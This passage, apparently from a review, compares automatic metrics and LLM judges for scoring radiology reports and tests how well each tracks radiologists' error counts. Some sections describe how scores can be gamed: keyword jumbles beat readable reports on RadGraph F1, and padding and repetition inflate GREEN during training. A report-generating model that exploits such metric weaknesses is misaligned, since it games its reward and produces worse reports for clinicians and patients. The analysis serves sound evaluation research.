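RadGraph improves on word overlap by giving Candidate C no credit for "effusion", which it labels as absent in the candidate and present in the reference. The candidate still gets credit for "pleural".

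### A keyword list that beats a readable report

In the supplement to *REVA-PO*, Guo and colleagues show that a report can score well on RadGraph F1 without being readable. Their reference report describes a normal X-ray, with clear lungs, no pleural effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. One candidate report makes the same points in ordinary prose. The other is a jumble of the reference's keywords, beginning "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no".

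| Candidate | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, correct report | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Jumbled keywords | 0.750 | 0.029 |

Guo and colleagues blame the extractor, which picks out isolated clinical terms whether or not they form sentences. They call the result "reward inversion", because a model trained on this score would get more reward for the worse report. The gap has two other causes. The readable report loses marks for using synonyms, with "cardiac silhouette is unremarkable" and "osseous abnormalities" where the reference has "heart size" and "bony structures". And if the score compares sets, as the versions by Delbrouck and colleagues do, repeating a keyword does not lower it. BLEU penalises repetition through clipping, and it rewards matching word sequences, of which the jumble has few.

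The example shows that RadGraph F1 doesn't check whether wording is plausible, so a model trained on it needs another safeguard, such as the KL penalty. It is a single example, chosen to make this point, and it doesn't show that a model would ever write this way. A readable report that copied the reference's nouns would easily have scored higher than the jumble.

### Errors in the extraction

The calculations so far assume that the extractor makes no errors. Candidate A's F1 is 1 if CheXbert labels "trace fluid at the left costophrenic angle" as a pleural effusion, but 0 if it leaves the label blank, even though the report is accurate.

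RadGraph's extractor finds entities more reliably than relations. Jain and colleagues tested it on 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 50 from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection that was not in its training data.

| | Entities, MIMIC-CXR | Entities, CheXpert | Relations, MIMIC-CXR | Relations, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph extractor | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Second radiologist | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

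The values are F1 scores against radiologists' annotations. The radiologists' agreement with each other fell even further than the F1 score, so the drop from 0.82 to 0.73 may not simply reflect a failure to adapt to another hospital. Their Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.841 for relations in MIMIC-CXR to 0.397 in CheXpert. Often there was no single right graph. For "bands of coarse linear opacity", one radiologist had all three descriptive words modify "opacity", and the other linked them in a chain. The rules don't prescribe one correct answer for "right greater than left pleural effusions" either. Two reports can therefore end up with different relations even when both are faithful.

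Uncertain observations had the lowest F1 of any entity type, about 0.70 in both collections. This matters because much of a radiologist's judgement goes into choices such as whether to write "pneumonia" or "possible pneumonia".

*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* argues from these error rates that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1 on RadGraph F1, and puts typical published results between about 0.15 and 0.49. This argument applies only to reports worded differently from the reference, because an exact copy gets the same graph, mistakes included, and scores 1. Extraction errors lower the score only when the extractor treats two different wordings differently. They therefore penalise paraphrase further, on top of the metric's requirement for identical words, and readers can't tell from a low score how much of the shortfall is due to false statements.

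CheXbert also has trouble with reports from outside its training data. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* found that CheXbert's performance varied on the study's own collection of reports. The study calculated F1 with both CheXbert and a second labeller built from the language model DeepSeek.

### RaTEScore

*RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also extracts entities but doesn't require their words to be identical. It sorts them into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and the negated forms of the last two. In "No evidence of pleural effusion", for example, "pleural effusion" is a non-abnormality. The extractor was trained on reports from nine kinds of imaging, so the score isn't limited to chest X-rays.

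A second model, BioLORD, turns each entity's name into a vector, with medical synonyms such as "lung" and "pulmonary" close together. Each candidate entity is paired with the reference entity whose vector is most similar by cosine. If the two have different types, the cosine is multiplied by a penalty p. The score in one direction is a weighted average over the candidate's entities:

S = Σⱼ Wⱼ × similarityⱼ / Σⱼ Wⱼ

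The weight W depends on the types of the two paired entities, so a match between abnormalities can count for more than a match between normal findings. Zhao and colleagues reason that readers assume a body part is normal unless told otherwise. They fitted W and p to a small set of radiologists' ratings. Repeating the calculation from the reference's side gives a counterpart to recall, and RaTEScore is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

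Candidate A should benefit, since "fluid" can now match "effusion". Candidate C's denied effusion still matches the real one by name, so it gets p times the full similarity. The fitted value of p determines whether that penalty is severe enough. As with BERTScore, Candidate B loses very little if the vectors for "left" and "right" are close together.

### RadCliQ

Since each of these scores misses something different, another approach is to combine them. RadCliQ, short for Radiology Report Clinical Quality, is a linear regression that predicts how many errors radiologists would find in a report, which is why lower values are better. The first version used only BLEU and RadGraph F1:

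predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

Both scores are standardised, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A report with average scores has 1.642 predicted errors, and a report one standard deviation above average on both scores has 0.557. The coefficients came from six radiologists' error counts on 200 candidate reports. In May 2023, the research group rajpurkarlab (2023) updated its public code to RadCliQ-v1, the version now in use, which also includes BERTScore and CheXbert vector similarity.

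RadCliQ's weights are fitted to radiologists' error counts, so its score is a predicted number of errors, and it came closer to those counts than its components did. Fitting the weights cannot supply information that all the components lack. The first version predicts the most errors for candidate A, the only correct report, because A has the lowest BLEU-2 and the lowest RadGraph F1 of the four candidates. This is true whatever averages and standard deviations are used to standardise the scores. Adding CheXbert similarity helps A against the normal template, which has the wrong labels, but not against the wrong-side report, which has the same labels as A.

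A combined score is also harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues raise this objection and add that RadCliQ is hard to replicate because each component has its own versions and settings. A model's RadCliQ could improve because the model misses fewer findings or just because its phrasing is closer to the reference, and only the separate scores can help distinguish the two.

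## Scores given by a language model: GREEN and its successors

RadGraph F1 treats "trace fluid" and "effusion" as unrelated, and CheXbert F1 ignores which side the effusion is on. A large language model can in principle handle both cases, because it can compare what two sentences mean. Several newer scores therefore use one as a judge, which lists the differences between the reference and candidate reports and marks the ones that matter. Later papers usually compare their own judges with GREEN (Generative Radiology Report Evaluation and Error Notation).

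### How GREEN works

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, began with 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports from six public collections. They produced the candidates in five ways, with 20,000 pairs for each:

- pairing the reference with a random report
- deleting and shuffling the reference's sentences
- having a trained model write a report from the image
- finding the most similar report by BERTScore
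- altering entities that RadGraph had found, for example their size or location

GPT-4 compared the two reports in each pair, then explained and counted the differences. The team then trained smaller open models to reproduce GPT-4's answers and chose one with 7 billion parameters, which a hospital can run without sending patients' reports to an outside company. It takes about a second per report when it processes four at a time, while GPT-4 took up to 22 seconds. Even so, scoring the 1.2 million reports that Gundersen and colleagues' model wrote during training would take one A100 graphics processor about 15 days.

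The judge counts errors in six categories:

- (a) a finding that the reference does not contain
- (b) a finding missing from the candidate
- (c) a wrong location
- (d) a wrong severity
- (e) a comparison with an earlier study that the reference does not make
- (f) a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier study

It labels each error clinically significant or insignificant and lists the findings on which the reports match. A short program reads the counts from the answer and calculates

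GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

The score is 0 if nothing matches. Insignificant errors do not enter the formula.

One of the GPT-4 answers used to train the smaller model shows how the score is calculated. The reference describes faint infiltrates in the "upper middle right field", a doubtful finding behind the heart, clear costophrenic sinuses and nothing else of note. The candidate moves the infiltrates to the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 counted one significant location error and three matched findings, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. The candidate gets no partial credit for placing the infiltrates on the correct side. "No other notable findings" counts as much as a correctly reported disease. GPT-4 also missed that "faint" had become "subpleural", so the smaller model learned from answers that contained mistakes.

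The six categories come from ReXVal, a set of 200 candidate reports whose error counts were used to set RadCliQ's weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, consider the categories too coarse because none is specifically for wrong measurements, contradictions within the report or misplaced certainty. A judge can file some of these errors under severity or false findings, but the category then shows little about what went wrong.

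GREEN also has more than one version, so two papers that report GREEN may have used different models to score reports. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version on the original data plus 50,000 pairs from other kinds of imaging, including CT, MRI and ultrasound.

### Scoring the four candidates

The example reference has three findings: a normal heart size, a small left effusion and no pneumothorax. A sensible judge would count as follows.

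| Candidate | Matched findings | Significant errors | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B (wrong side) | 2 | 1 (location) | 0.67 |
| C (normal template) | 2 | 1 (missing finding) | 0.67 |
| D (invented finding) | 3 | 1 (false finding) | 0.75 |

GREEN ranks the correct paraphrase above all three flawed reports, which BLEU, ROUGE-L, CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 all failed to do. But this result depends on the judge's decisions, and each decision has a large effect in a short report. If the judge counts Candidate B's mistake as two errors, a false right effusion and a missing left one, B drops to 0.50. If it classes atelectasis as insignificant, D rises to 1. If it counts "trace" instead of "small" as a significant change in severity, A falls to 0.67.

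The judge receives two texts and no image, so GREEN still measures agreement with the reference report, even where that report is wrong or incomplete. The judge's explanations make this easy to forget. In the training answer above, for example, GPT-4 wrote that the infiltrates "are in the upper middle right field" without having seen the X-ray.

The ratio also discards information that the judge has already produced. Candidates B and C have the same score, although one would direct a doctor to the wrong side of the chest and the other would suggest that there is nothing to treat. A report with two matches and one significant error scores 0.67, as does a report with twenty matches and ten significant errors. A report with no matches scores 0 whether it has one significant error or ten.

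Normal findings can outweigh a serious omission. If a reference contains nine normal findings and a large pneumothorax, a candidate that repeats the nine and omits the pneumothorax scores 0.90. A candidate that reports only the pneumothorax could score as little as 0.10 if the judge counts each missing normal finding as a significant error. *RadAgent* (2026), which presents an AI agent for reading chest CT scans, reports that its GREEN scores could fall drastically when a candidate concentrated on abnormalities and the reference listed many normal findings, while a template full of normal findings could score well without the important ones.

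### What padding does to the score

Padding can raise a ratio score, because the ratio rises whenever added text produces matches without adding errors. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 200 ReXVal candidates by lengthening each one in three ways.

| Added text | Average change in GREEN | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report again | +0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
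| Five generic normal statements | −0.06 | −0.10 to −0.02 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | −0.32 | −0.40 to −0.25 |

Repetition adds no information, so a sound score should not change. GREEN may rise because the judge counts a repeated finding as a second match. Candidate C would then go from two matches to four, while its one error, the omitted effusion, would still count once, so the formula would raise its score from 2/3 to 4/5. Candidate D's error is in the text, so a judge that counts everything twice would find six matches and two errors, and the score would stay at 0.75. If this explanation is right, repetition mainly helps reports that omit findings. The test measured only the total scores, so it does not confirm the explanation.

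The candidates' ranking hardly changed in the test because every candidate was twice as long. A model would gain an advantage if it repeated itself and its competitors did not, and training with GREEN scoring the reports did make them longer and more repetitive.

Padding a report with invented findings can lower its score. Three unsupported findings, all judged significant, would take Candidate B from 2/3 to 2/6. That drop of 0.33 is close to the average drop that Corbière and colleagues measured.

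The effect of normal statements depends on what the references contain. *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (2025) tested a step that adds normal statements to generated reports. Average GREEN rose from 0.392 to 0.470, and for the pelvis it rose from 0.526 to 0.708, perhaps because those references list more normal findings. BLEU fell from 0.264 to 0.207, and RaTEScore barely changed. A normal statement adds a match if it also occurs in the reference but can add an error if the reference lacks or contradicts it, which may be why the generic statements lowered the scores of the chest X-ray reports.

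### Two-way entailment in RadFact

RadFact has no error categories. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, developed it to evaluate their chest X-ray model of that name. A language model takes each statement in one report and decides whether the other report entails it, meaning that the statement must be true if the other report is. Doing this in both directions gives two scores:

logical precision = candidate statements that the reference entails / all candidate statements

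logical recall = reference statements that the candidate entails / all reference statements

Candidate D has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which shows that it added something and left nothing out. A vague candidate keeps its precision but loses recall, because the reference entails "There is a pleural effusion", but that sentence does not entail "Small left pleural effusion". Candidates B and C remain tied at 0.67 on both measures. RadFact does not weight findings by clinical significance, so a missed pneumothorax lowers the score as much as a missed remark about the spine.

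Bannur and colleagues describe logical precision as a measure of how truthful the generated text is. MAIRA-2 scored 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR. The other 47.1% of its statements include contradictions of the reference report, but also any true statements about things the radiologist did not mention.

### Severity and patient context in CRIMSON

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight each finding by its consequences. Their judge, GPT-5.2, extracts only the abnormal findings from each report and gives each a weight w:

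| Finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Moderate pleural effusion |
| Neither, but worth recording | 0.25 | Cervical rib |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related spine changes |

The judge also receives the patient's age and the reason for the study, when available. Calcification of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old, but it may count as actionable in a 25-year-old, in whom it is unusual.

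A finding that both reports contain earns credit, which shrinks if the candidate gets a detail wrong. Each significant error of detail, such as the wrong side, adds 0.5 to a penalty e:

credit = w × w / (w + e)

score = (total credit − weight of false findings) / weight of the reference's findings

A further formula keeps negative scores above −1. If the reference has no findings with any weight, a candidate without false findings scores 1.

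Suppose the judge gives the small effusion a weight of 0.5 and the atelectasis 0.25. Candidate A scores 1, since Baharoon and colleagues treat a difference like "small" versus "tiny" as negligible. Candidate B earns a credit of 0.25 out of 0.5 and scores 0.50. Candidate D also scores 0.50, because its false finding cancels half of the credit. Candidate C scores 0 by design. Radiologists often start from a normal template, and a draft that scores below 0 would probably take more work to correct than the template.

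CRIMSON thus scores an effusion on the wrong side differently from a missed one, on the reasoning that a wrong-side report still draws the radiologist's attention to an effusion. Oddly, though, an urgent finding on the wrong side keeps a larger share of its credit than a minor one. The share is w/(w + 0.5), which is two thirds for an urgent finding and one third for a minor one. The absolute loss is still larger for the urgent finding, but a report whose only abnormality is a tension pneumothorax, placed on the wrong side, would score 0.67, more than Candidate B.

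CRIMSON leaves out normal findings, so padding a report with normal statements does not raise its score. But this also means CRIMSON cannot detect a missing pertinent negative. Corbière and colleagues object to this because a missing "no pneumothorax" may be the answer to the referring doctor's question.

Baharoon and colleagues also wrote RadJudge, a set of 30 test cases in which a score must rank candidate reports in the order three radiologists agreed on. CRIMSON passed all 30 and GREEN passed 10. GREEN passed all three cases on location errors, but only one of three on paraphrase and none of three on handling normal findings. The same team built CRIMSON on the principles these cases illustrate, so its perfect result mainly shows that it behaves as intended.

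### RadMatch's record of every finding

GREEN and CRIMSON each produce their list of errors in a single pass over both reports. RadMatch divides the work into three stages, so a reader can trace each error to a particular pair of findings.

1. A language model splits each report, read on its own, into single findings, including normal ones. It records such details as side, measurements and change over time, and assigns each finding to one of four levels: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
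2. The model pairs findings that concern the same thing, even when they disagree. A left and a right effusion can form a pair, as can "small effusion" and "no effusion", so each disagreement counts as one error instead of an omission plus an invention. A program checks that the model has accounted for every finding.
3. Fixed rules compare the side and whether a finding is normal or abnormal. The language model judges free-text details such as severity and certainty.

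RadMatch then reports the number of significant errors (those above the routine level) and the total number of errors. A missing normal statement counts as an error only if it matters to the case. On a scan for suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. RadMatch does not penalise an extra normal statement that contradicts nothing.

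The rules classify a small effusion as notable and atelectasis at the lung bases as routine, so candidates B and C have one significant error each. Candidate D has none, and its invented finding counts only toward the total number of errors. The table compares the four judges, using the CRIMSON weights assumed above and treating "trace" versus "small" as a minor difference.

| Candidate | GREEN | RadFact precision / recall | CRIMSON | RadMatch significant / all errors |
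|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 / 0 |
| B (wrong side) | 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 / 1 |
| C (normal template) | 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.00 | 1 / 1 |
| D (invented finding) | 0.75 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 / 1 |

Padding a report helps less when the metric counts errors, because correct findings cannot offset mistakes. In the padding test, repetition changed RadMatch's average count of all errors by 0.02, and adding five normal statements raised it by 0.08. Adding three hedged abnormal statements raised it by 2.33, close to the three errors they added.

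The separate stages make the count easier to check but not clearly more accurate. Corbière and colleagues found that when the same language model was asked for the number of significant errors in a single call, its counts followed radiologists' about as closely. The count also depends on which model is the judge. On the same ReXVal pairs, judges that agreed with radiologists about equally well counted between 1.40 and 1.62 errors per report, so only counts from the same judge are comparable.

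RadMatch doesn't use the image either, and it interprets the reference's silence about an abnormality as absence.

### Penalties for harmless rewording

All these judges have to distinguish clinically significant differences between reports from harmless ones, and Li and colleagues built the ReEvalMed benchmark to test how well they do it. It has 400 pairs of reports, half with a clinically significant error and half with only harmless changes. For example, changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm is significant, while changing "severe cardiomegaly" to "moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly" is harmless.

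*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test eight language models as judges. In the one-pass version, the model listed the differences and rated them in a single answer. In the two-pass version, it listed them first and then rated each one separately. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of five models classified correctly.

| Judge | Significant errors, one pass | Harmless changes, one pass | Significant errors, two passes | Harmless changes, two passes |
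|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5 | 64.0 | 97.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5 | 8.0 | 95.5 | 9.0 |

Most of the models caught nearly every significant error but also marked many harmless changes as significant. A judge that called every change significant would score 100 on the significant errors and 0 on the harmless changes, and Qwen3-8B came close to that. The second pass helped GPT-5.1 but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that greater reasoning effort did not consistently improve a judge's agreement with radiologists under GREEN-style instructions.

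For metrics that produce a number, Lu and colleagues chose the cut-off that made the lower of the two percentages as high as possible. CRIMSON correctly classified 75.0% of the significant errors and 80.5% of the harmless changes, while RadFact correctly classified 80.0% and 56.0%. GREEN did no better than chance, at 53.5% and 41.5%. BLEU did far worse than chance, at 19.0% on both, presumably because a harmless paraphrase often changes more words than a dangerous error does.

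GREEN's training data may explain part of its result. In a test set of 10,000 pairs, GPT-4 marked an average of 3.1 significant errors per pair and 0.15 insignificant ones. A model trained on such answers gets few examples of differences that do not matter. The result does not necessarily contradict the CT experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which GREEN was among the scores that rephrasing changed least. That experiment compared average scores before and after rephrasing, and an average can stay steady while GREEN misclassifies many individual pairs.

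The benchmark probably exaggerates the bias somewhat. Lu and colleagues count a language model as right on a harmless pair only if it lists at least one insignificant difference and no significant ones. A model that lists no differences gets no credit, although that is a reasonable response to a paraphrase. Some of the labels are also debatable. Li and colleagues treat the change from "a possible infiltrate" to "an infiltrate is likely present" as harmless, but it could matter to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics.

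Evidence from CT supports the same conclusion, however. For another benchmark, Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 insert errors into CT reports, and intended every error to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know which errors had been planted rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. When radiologists reviewed RadMatch's 100 significant-error calls, they kept 75 and downgraded 25.

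Training can make a judge model better at recognising harmless changes but worse at catching significant errors. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 4,000 report pairs, half with significant errors and half with harmless changes, and trained two small models on them. With two passes, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on harmless changes rose from 9.0% to 70.5%, but its accuracy on significant errors fell from 95.5% to 78.5%, so it missed about one in five. The gain may be smaller on other data, because Claude had analysed the benchmark's test pairs to decide what kinds of changes to write, though it was told not to copy them.

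## How closely each score follows radiologists' error counts

Researchers test a score on real reports by asking radiologists to count the errors in a few hundred candidates, then checking whether the candidates with fewer errors get better scores. In the main test sets, both the error counts and the scores come from comparing each candidate with the reference report, so high agreement is not evidence that better-scored reports describe the image more accurately.

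### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of candidates. A pair is concordant if the candidate with fewer errors has the better score, and discordant if it has the worse one. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. Error counts are small whole numbers and often tie, so most researchers use a version called tau-b:

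tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs with different scores × pairs with different error counts)

Suppose radiologists find no errors in Candidate A and one error each in B, C and D. Of the six pairs, only the three that include A differ in their error counts.

| Score | Concordant | Discordant | Pairs with different scores | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | −0.71 |
| RadGraph F1, averaged | 0 | 3 | 6 | −0.71 |
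| CheXbert F1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.52 |
| GREEN | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.77 |

CheXbert F1 gives A and B the same score, so it gets no credit for that pair. GREEN always ranks A first but still falls short of 1, because it scores D differently from B and C even though all three have the same number of errors.

### Pooled and within-study agreement

These four candidates all describe one X-ray, but a test set covers many patients, and tau can differ greatly depending on which pairs of candidates it includes. Pooled tau includes all pairs, even those from different patients, while within-study tau includes only pairs from the same study.

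Suppose one patient has a nearly normal X-ray, and three candidate reports contain 0, 1 and 2 errors and score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Another patient is in intensive care, and the three candidate reports contain 5, 6 and 7 errors and score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. For each patient the score rises with every added error, so the within-study tau is −1. When the reports are pooled, nine of the fifteen pairs compare reports for different patients. All nine are concordant, because the sicker patient's reports have more errors and lower scores, and the other six are discordant. The pooled tau is therefore (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20, which is positive because the score separates easy patients from hard ones, even though it ranks each patient's reports backwards.

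In a real test set, pairs from different patients make up an even larger share. A set of 624 candidates, three per study, has 194,376 pairs, and only 624 of them (0.3%) join two reports on the same study. Those are the relevant pairs for training, because GRPO and preference optimization only compare reports on the same image.

### The four test sets

For **ReXVal**, Yu, Endo and colleagues (*Patterns*, 2023) started from 50 MIMIC-CXR reports. For each one, they retrieved four reports on other patients to serve as candidates, rather than having a model write them. Each candidate was chosen to score as high as possible on one metric (BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity or RadGraph F1). Six radiologists then counted the errors in the 200 candidates. They found an average of 1.64 errors per candidate, of which 1.17 were clinically significant. RadCliQ's weights come from these same counts,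 so its result on ReXVal is not an independent test.

For **RadEvalExpert**, Xu and colleagues took 208 references (148 findings sections and 60 impressions) from three chest X-ray collections. CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model released with the CheXpert Plus collection each wrote a candidate for every reference. Radiologists marked errors in ReXVal's six categories and a seventh for garbled or ungrammatical text. The candidates are much worse than ReXVal's, averaging 3.94 significant errors each.

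**RadPref** has 100 reference reports with two candidates each. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 to 5 and listed its errors. Baharoon and colleagues describe the candidates as a random mix of model-written, retrieved and edited reports, but according to Corbière and colleagues, every pair in the released data has one report from MedGemma and one from a GPT model. If one model's reports are usually better, a score could do well on these pairs by distinguishing between the two models' reports.

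**MetricEval-BodyCT** is the only CT set of the four and covers 50 chest studies and 50 of the abdomen and pelvis. Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each reference three times, with up to seven planted errors, while keeping style and length consistent across the three versions. Two radiologists read each of the 300 candidates and together logged 1,582 errors. Of these, 57% were invented findings, 14% errors of certainty and only 9% omissions, so the set mainly tests whether a score detects unsupported findings.

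### Agreement by score and test set

All values below are pooled, and a positive value means that reports with better scores had fewer errors. The ReXVal column uses all errors, while the other three use only significant errors.

Ostmeier and colleagues computed the ReXVal figures for BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and GREEN, and supplied the value for agreement between radiologists. Xu and colleagues computed the RadEvalExpert figures for the same six scores, CheXbert and SRR-BERT, a labeller similar to CheXbert but with 55 labels. Corbière and colleagues computed all the other figures, including all of the last two columns.

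| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| CheXbert | – | −0.07 | – | – |
| SRR-BERT | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
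| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |

How closely a score follows radiologists' error counts often depends more on the test set than on the score. ROUGE-L falls from 0.56 on ReXVal to 0.04 on RadEvalExpert, and RadGraph F1 falls from 0.57 to 0.01. ReXVal was the first of these sets, and early opinions of the scores were based on it. *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2023) cites Yu and colleagues as ranking RadGraph F1 closest to human judgement, followed by BERTScore, BLEU-2 and CheXbert.

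Even within ReXVal, a metric's tau depends on how the candidate reports were retrieved. Baharoon and colleagues calculated tau between each metric and the number of significant errors separately for each of the four groups of 50 candidates. BLEU reached 0.52 on the candidates chosen for high BLEU but only 0.13 on those chosen for high RadGraph F1. CheXbert, which has no overall ReXVal figure in the table, ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. GREEN and CRIMSON varied less, from 0.61 to 0.71. With only 50 reports per group, the 95% intervals often extend 0.15 or more on either side, so some of this variation is due to chance.

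RadMatch leads every column. Its developers also built the CT set and ran most of the comparisons, so some caution is warranted, although RadEvalExpert and RadPref come from other teams. Part of its lead on ReXVal comes from reporting a count. When Ostmeier and colleagues used the number of errors GREEN's judge had found instead of the GREEN ratio, agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.79, the same as RadMatch. The judge had found roughly the right number of errors, but dividing by matched findings lowered agreement with the radiologists' counts.

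A newer judge model doesn't help much either. When Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight language models, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.80 on ReXVal and the much smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.82. Only the smallest model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, did badly throughout, scoring 0.17 on significant CT errors.

RadMatch's advantage is smaller when candidates are compared within a single study. On RadEvalExpert, its lead over CRIMSON fell from 0.27 to 0.10 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.20) when Corbière and colleagues counted only pairs of candidates for the same study. On RadPref, they also compared the difference between the two candidates' scores with the difference between the radiologists' ratings, and CRIMSON and RadMatch tied at 0.64.

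### Word count as a control

A tau of 0.6 means little without knowing what a trivial score would get. In an appendix, Corbière and colleagues test one such score, the number of words in the candidate report, which requires no medical knowledge, image or reference report to calculate. The RadEvalExpert column below again uses significant errors, and the other columns use all errors. The values come from their own runs, so GREEN differs by 0.01 from the previous table on the first two sets.

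| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Corbière and colleagues don't state the direction of the word-count correlation, but presumably longer candidates had more errors. ReXVal's candidates describe other patients, so each additional sentence could be wrong for the patient in question.

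On ReXVal, BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 follow radiologists' error counts no better than the candidate report's length does. GREEN, RadCliQ and CRIMSON beat length by at most 0.06, which is within the margin of error for 200 reports. A paper that justifies any of these seven scores by its ReXVal correlation has therefore not shown that comparing the candidate with the reference report contributed anything. The error counts, at about 0.79, do beat length by more than the margin of error.

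The control doesn't prove that GREEN measures length, because two quantities can each have a tau of about 0.6 with the error count for different reasons. A direct check would compare GREEN with radiologists among candidates of similar length. On RadPref, GREEN reaches 0.62 and word count only 0.21, which is some evidence in GREEN's favour. On MetricEval-BodyCT, word count is useless by design, so GREEN's 0.16 probably reflects content, but only weakly.

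### Why GREEN can be the best score and still trail word count

On RadEvalExpert, word count (0.24) is slightly ahead of GREEN (0.19), but the gap is too small to prove that length is the better guide, as the interval for GREEN runs from 0.12 to 0.25. Xu and colleagues, who built the set, concluded that GREEN was "the most reliable single metric for tracking clinically significant errors". GREEN came first of the nine scores they compared, with a pooled tau of 0.18. Word count wasn't among them, so the two results are compatible. Corbière and colleagues pooled the same 624 candidates, got almost the same value for GREEN, and added word count as a baseline, which the original comparison lacked.

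Pooling probably makes word count track error counts more closely here. RadEvalExpert mixes findings sections with impressions, which are usually much shorter and so have less room for error. Sicker patients also tend to have longer reports with more to get wrong. Neither difference would help in choosing between three drafts of the same section for the same patient.

Xu and colleagues also give a "blocked" tau, which they describe as a within-study measure. GREEN again came first, at 0.20, ahead of BERTScore at 0.16 and BLEU at 0.15. But Corbière and colleagues, who followed the benchmark's scripts, report that for each score the scripts keep only the studies in which it gave the three candidates different values, and then pool the reports from those studies. BLEU's figure is therefore based on 89 studies, GREEN's on 159 and BERTScore's on 188, and most pairs still compare reports on different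 patients. Neither team gives a within-study result for word count, so it is unknown whether GREEN is better than word count at choosing between drafts of one X-ray report.

CheXbert did worst in the pooled comparison. Its scores rose slightly as significant errors increased, when they should have fallen (tau 0.07, interval 0.01 to 0.14). A likely cause is that normal reports have few positive labels, so an almost faultless report on a normal X-ray can score near zero. A report on a very sick patient can match several labels and still contain many errors.

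Other results from Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. The findings written by the CheXpert Plus model had a slightly higher GREEN score on the ReXGradient-160K collection than on MIMIC-CXR (33.6 against 30.6, on a scale of 100), but a 14-label CheXbert F1 less than half as high (21.0 against 47.4). Pooling reports from both collections would then make CheXbert look worse at comparing reports on similar patients than it is.

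The label-based scores look better when judged only on significant omissions. In the blocked analysis, SRR-BERT and CheXbert had taus of 0.51 and 0.50 with these errors, twice GREEN's 0.25. For invented findings, GREEN had the highest tau of the nine scores, but it was only 0.08 and its interval included zero. All nine would therefore have been almost no help to a developer trying to detect unsupported findings in RadEvalExpert. Corbière and colleagues report that the newer judges do better on invented findings, with 0.41 for RadMatch and 0.36 for CRIMSON.

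### Conflicting results for GREEN on CT

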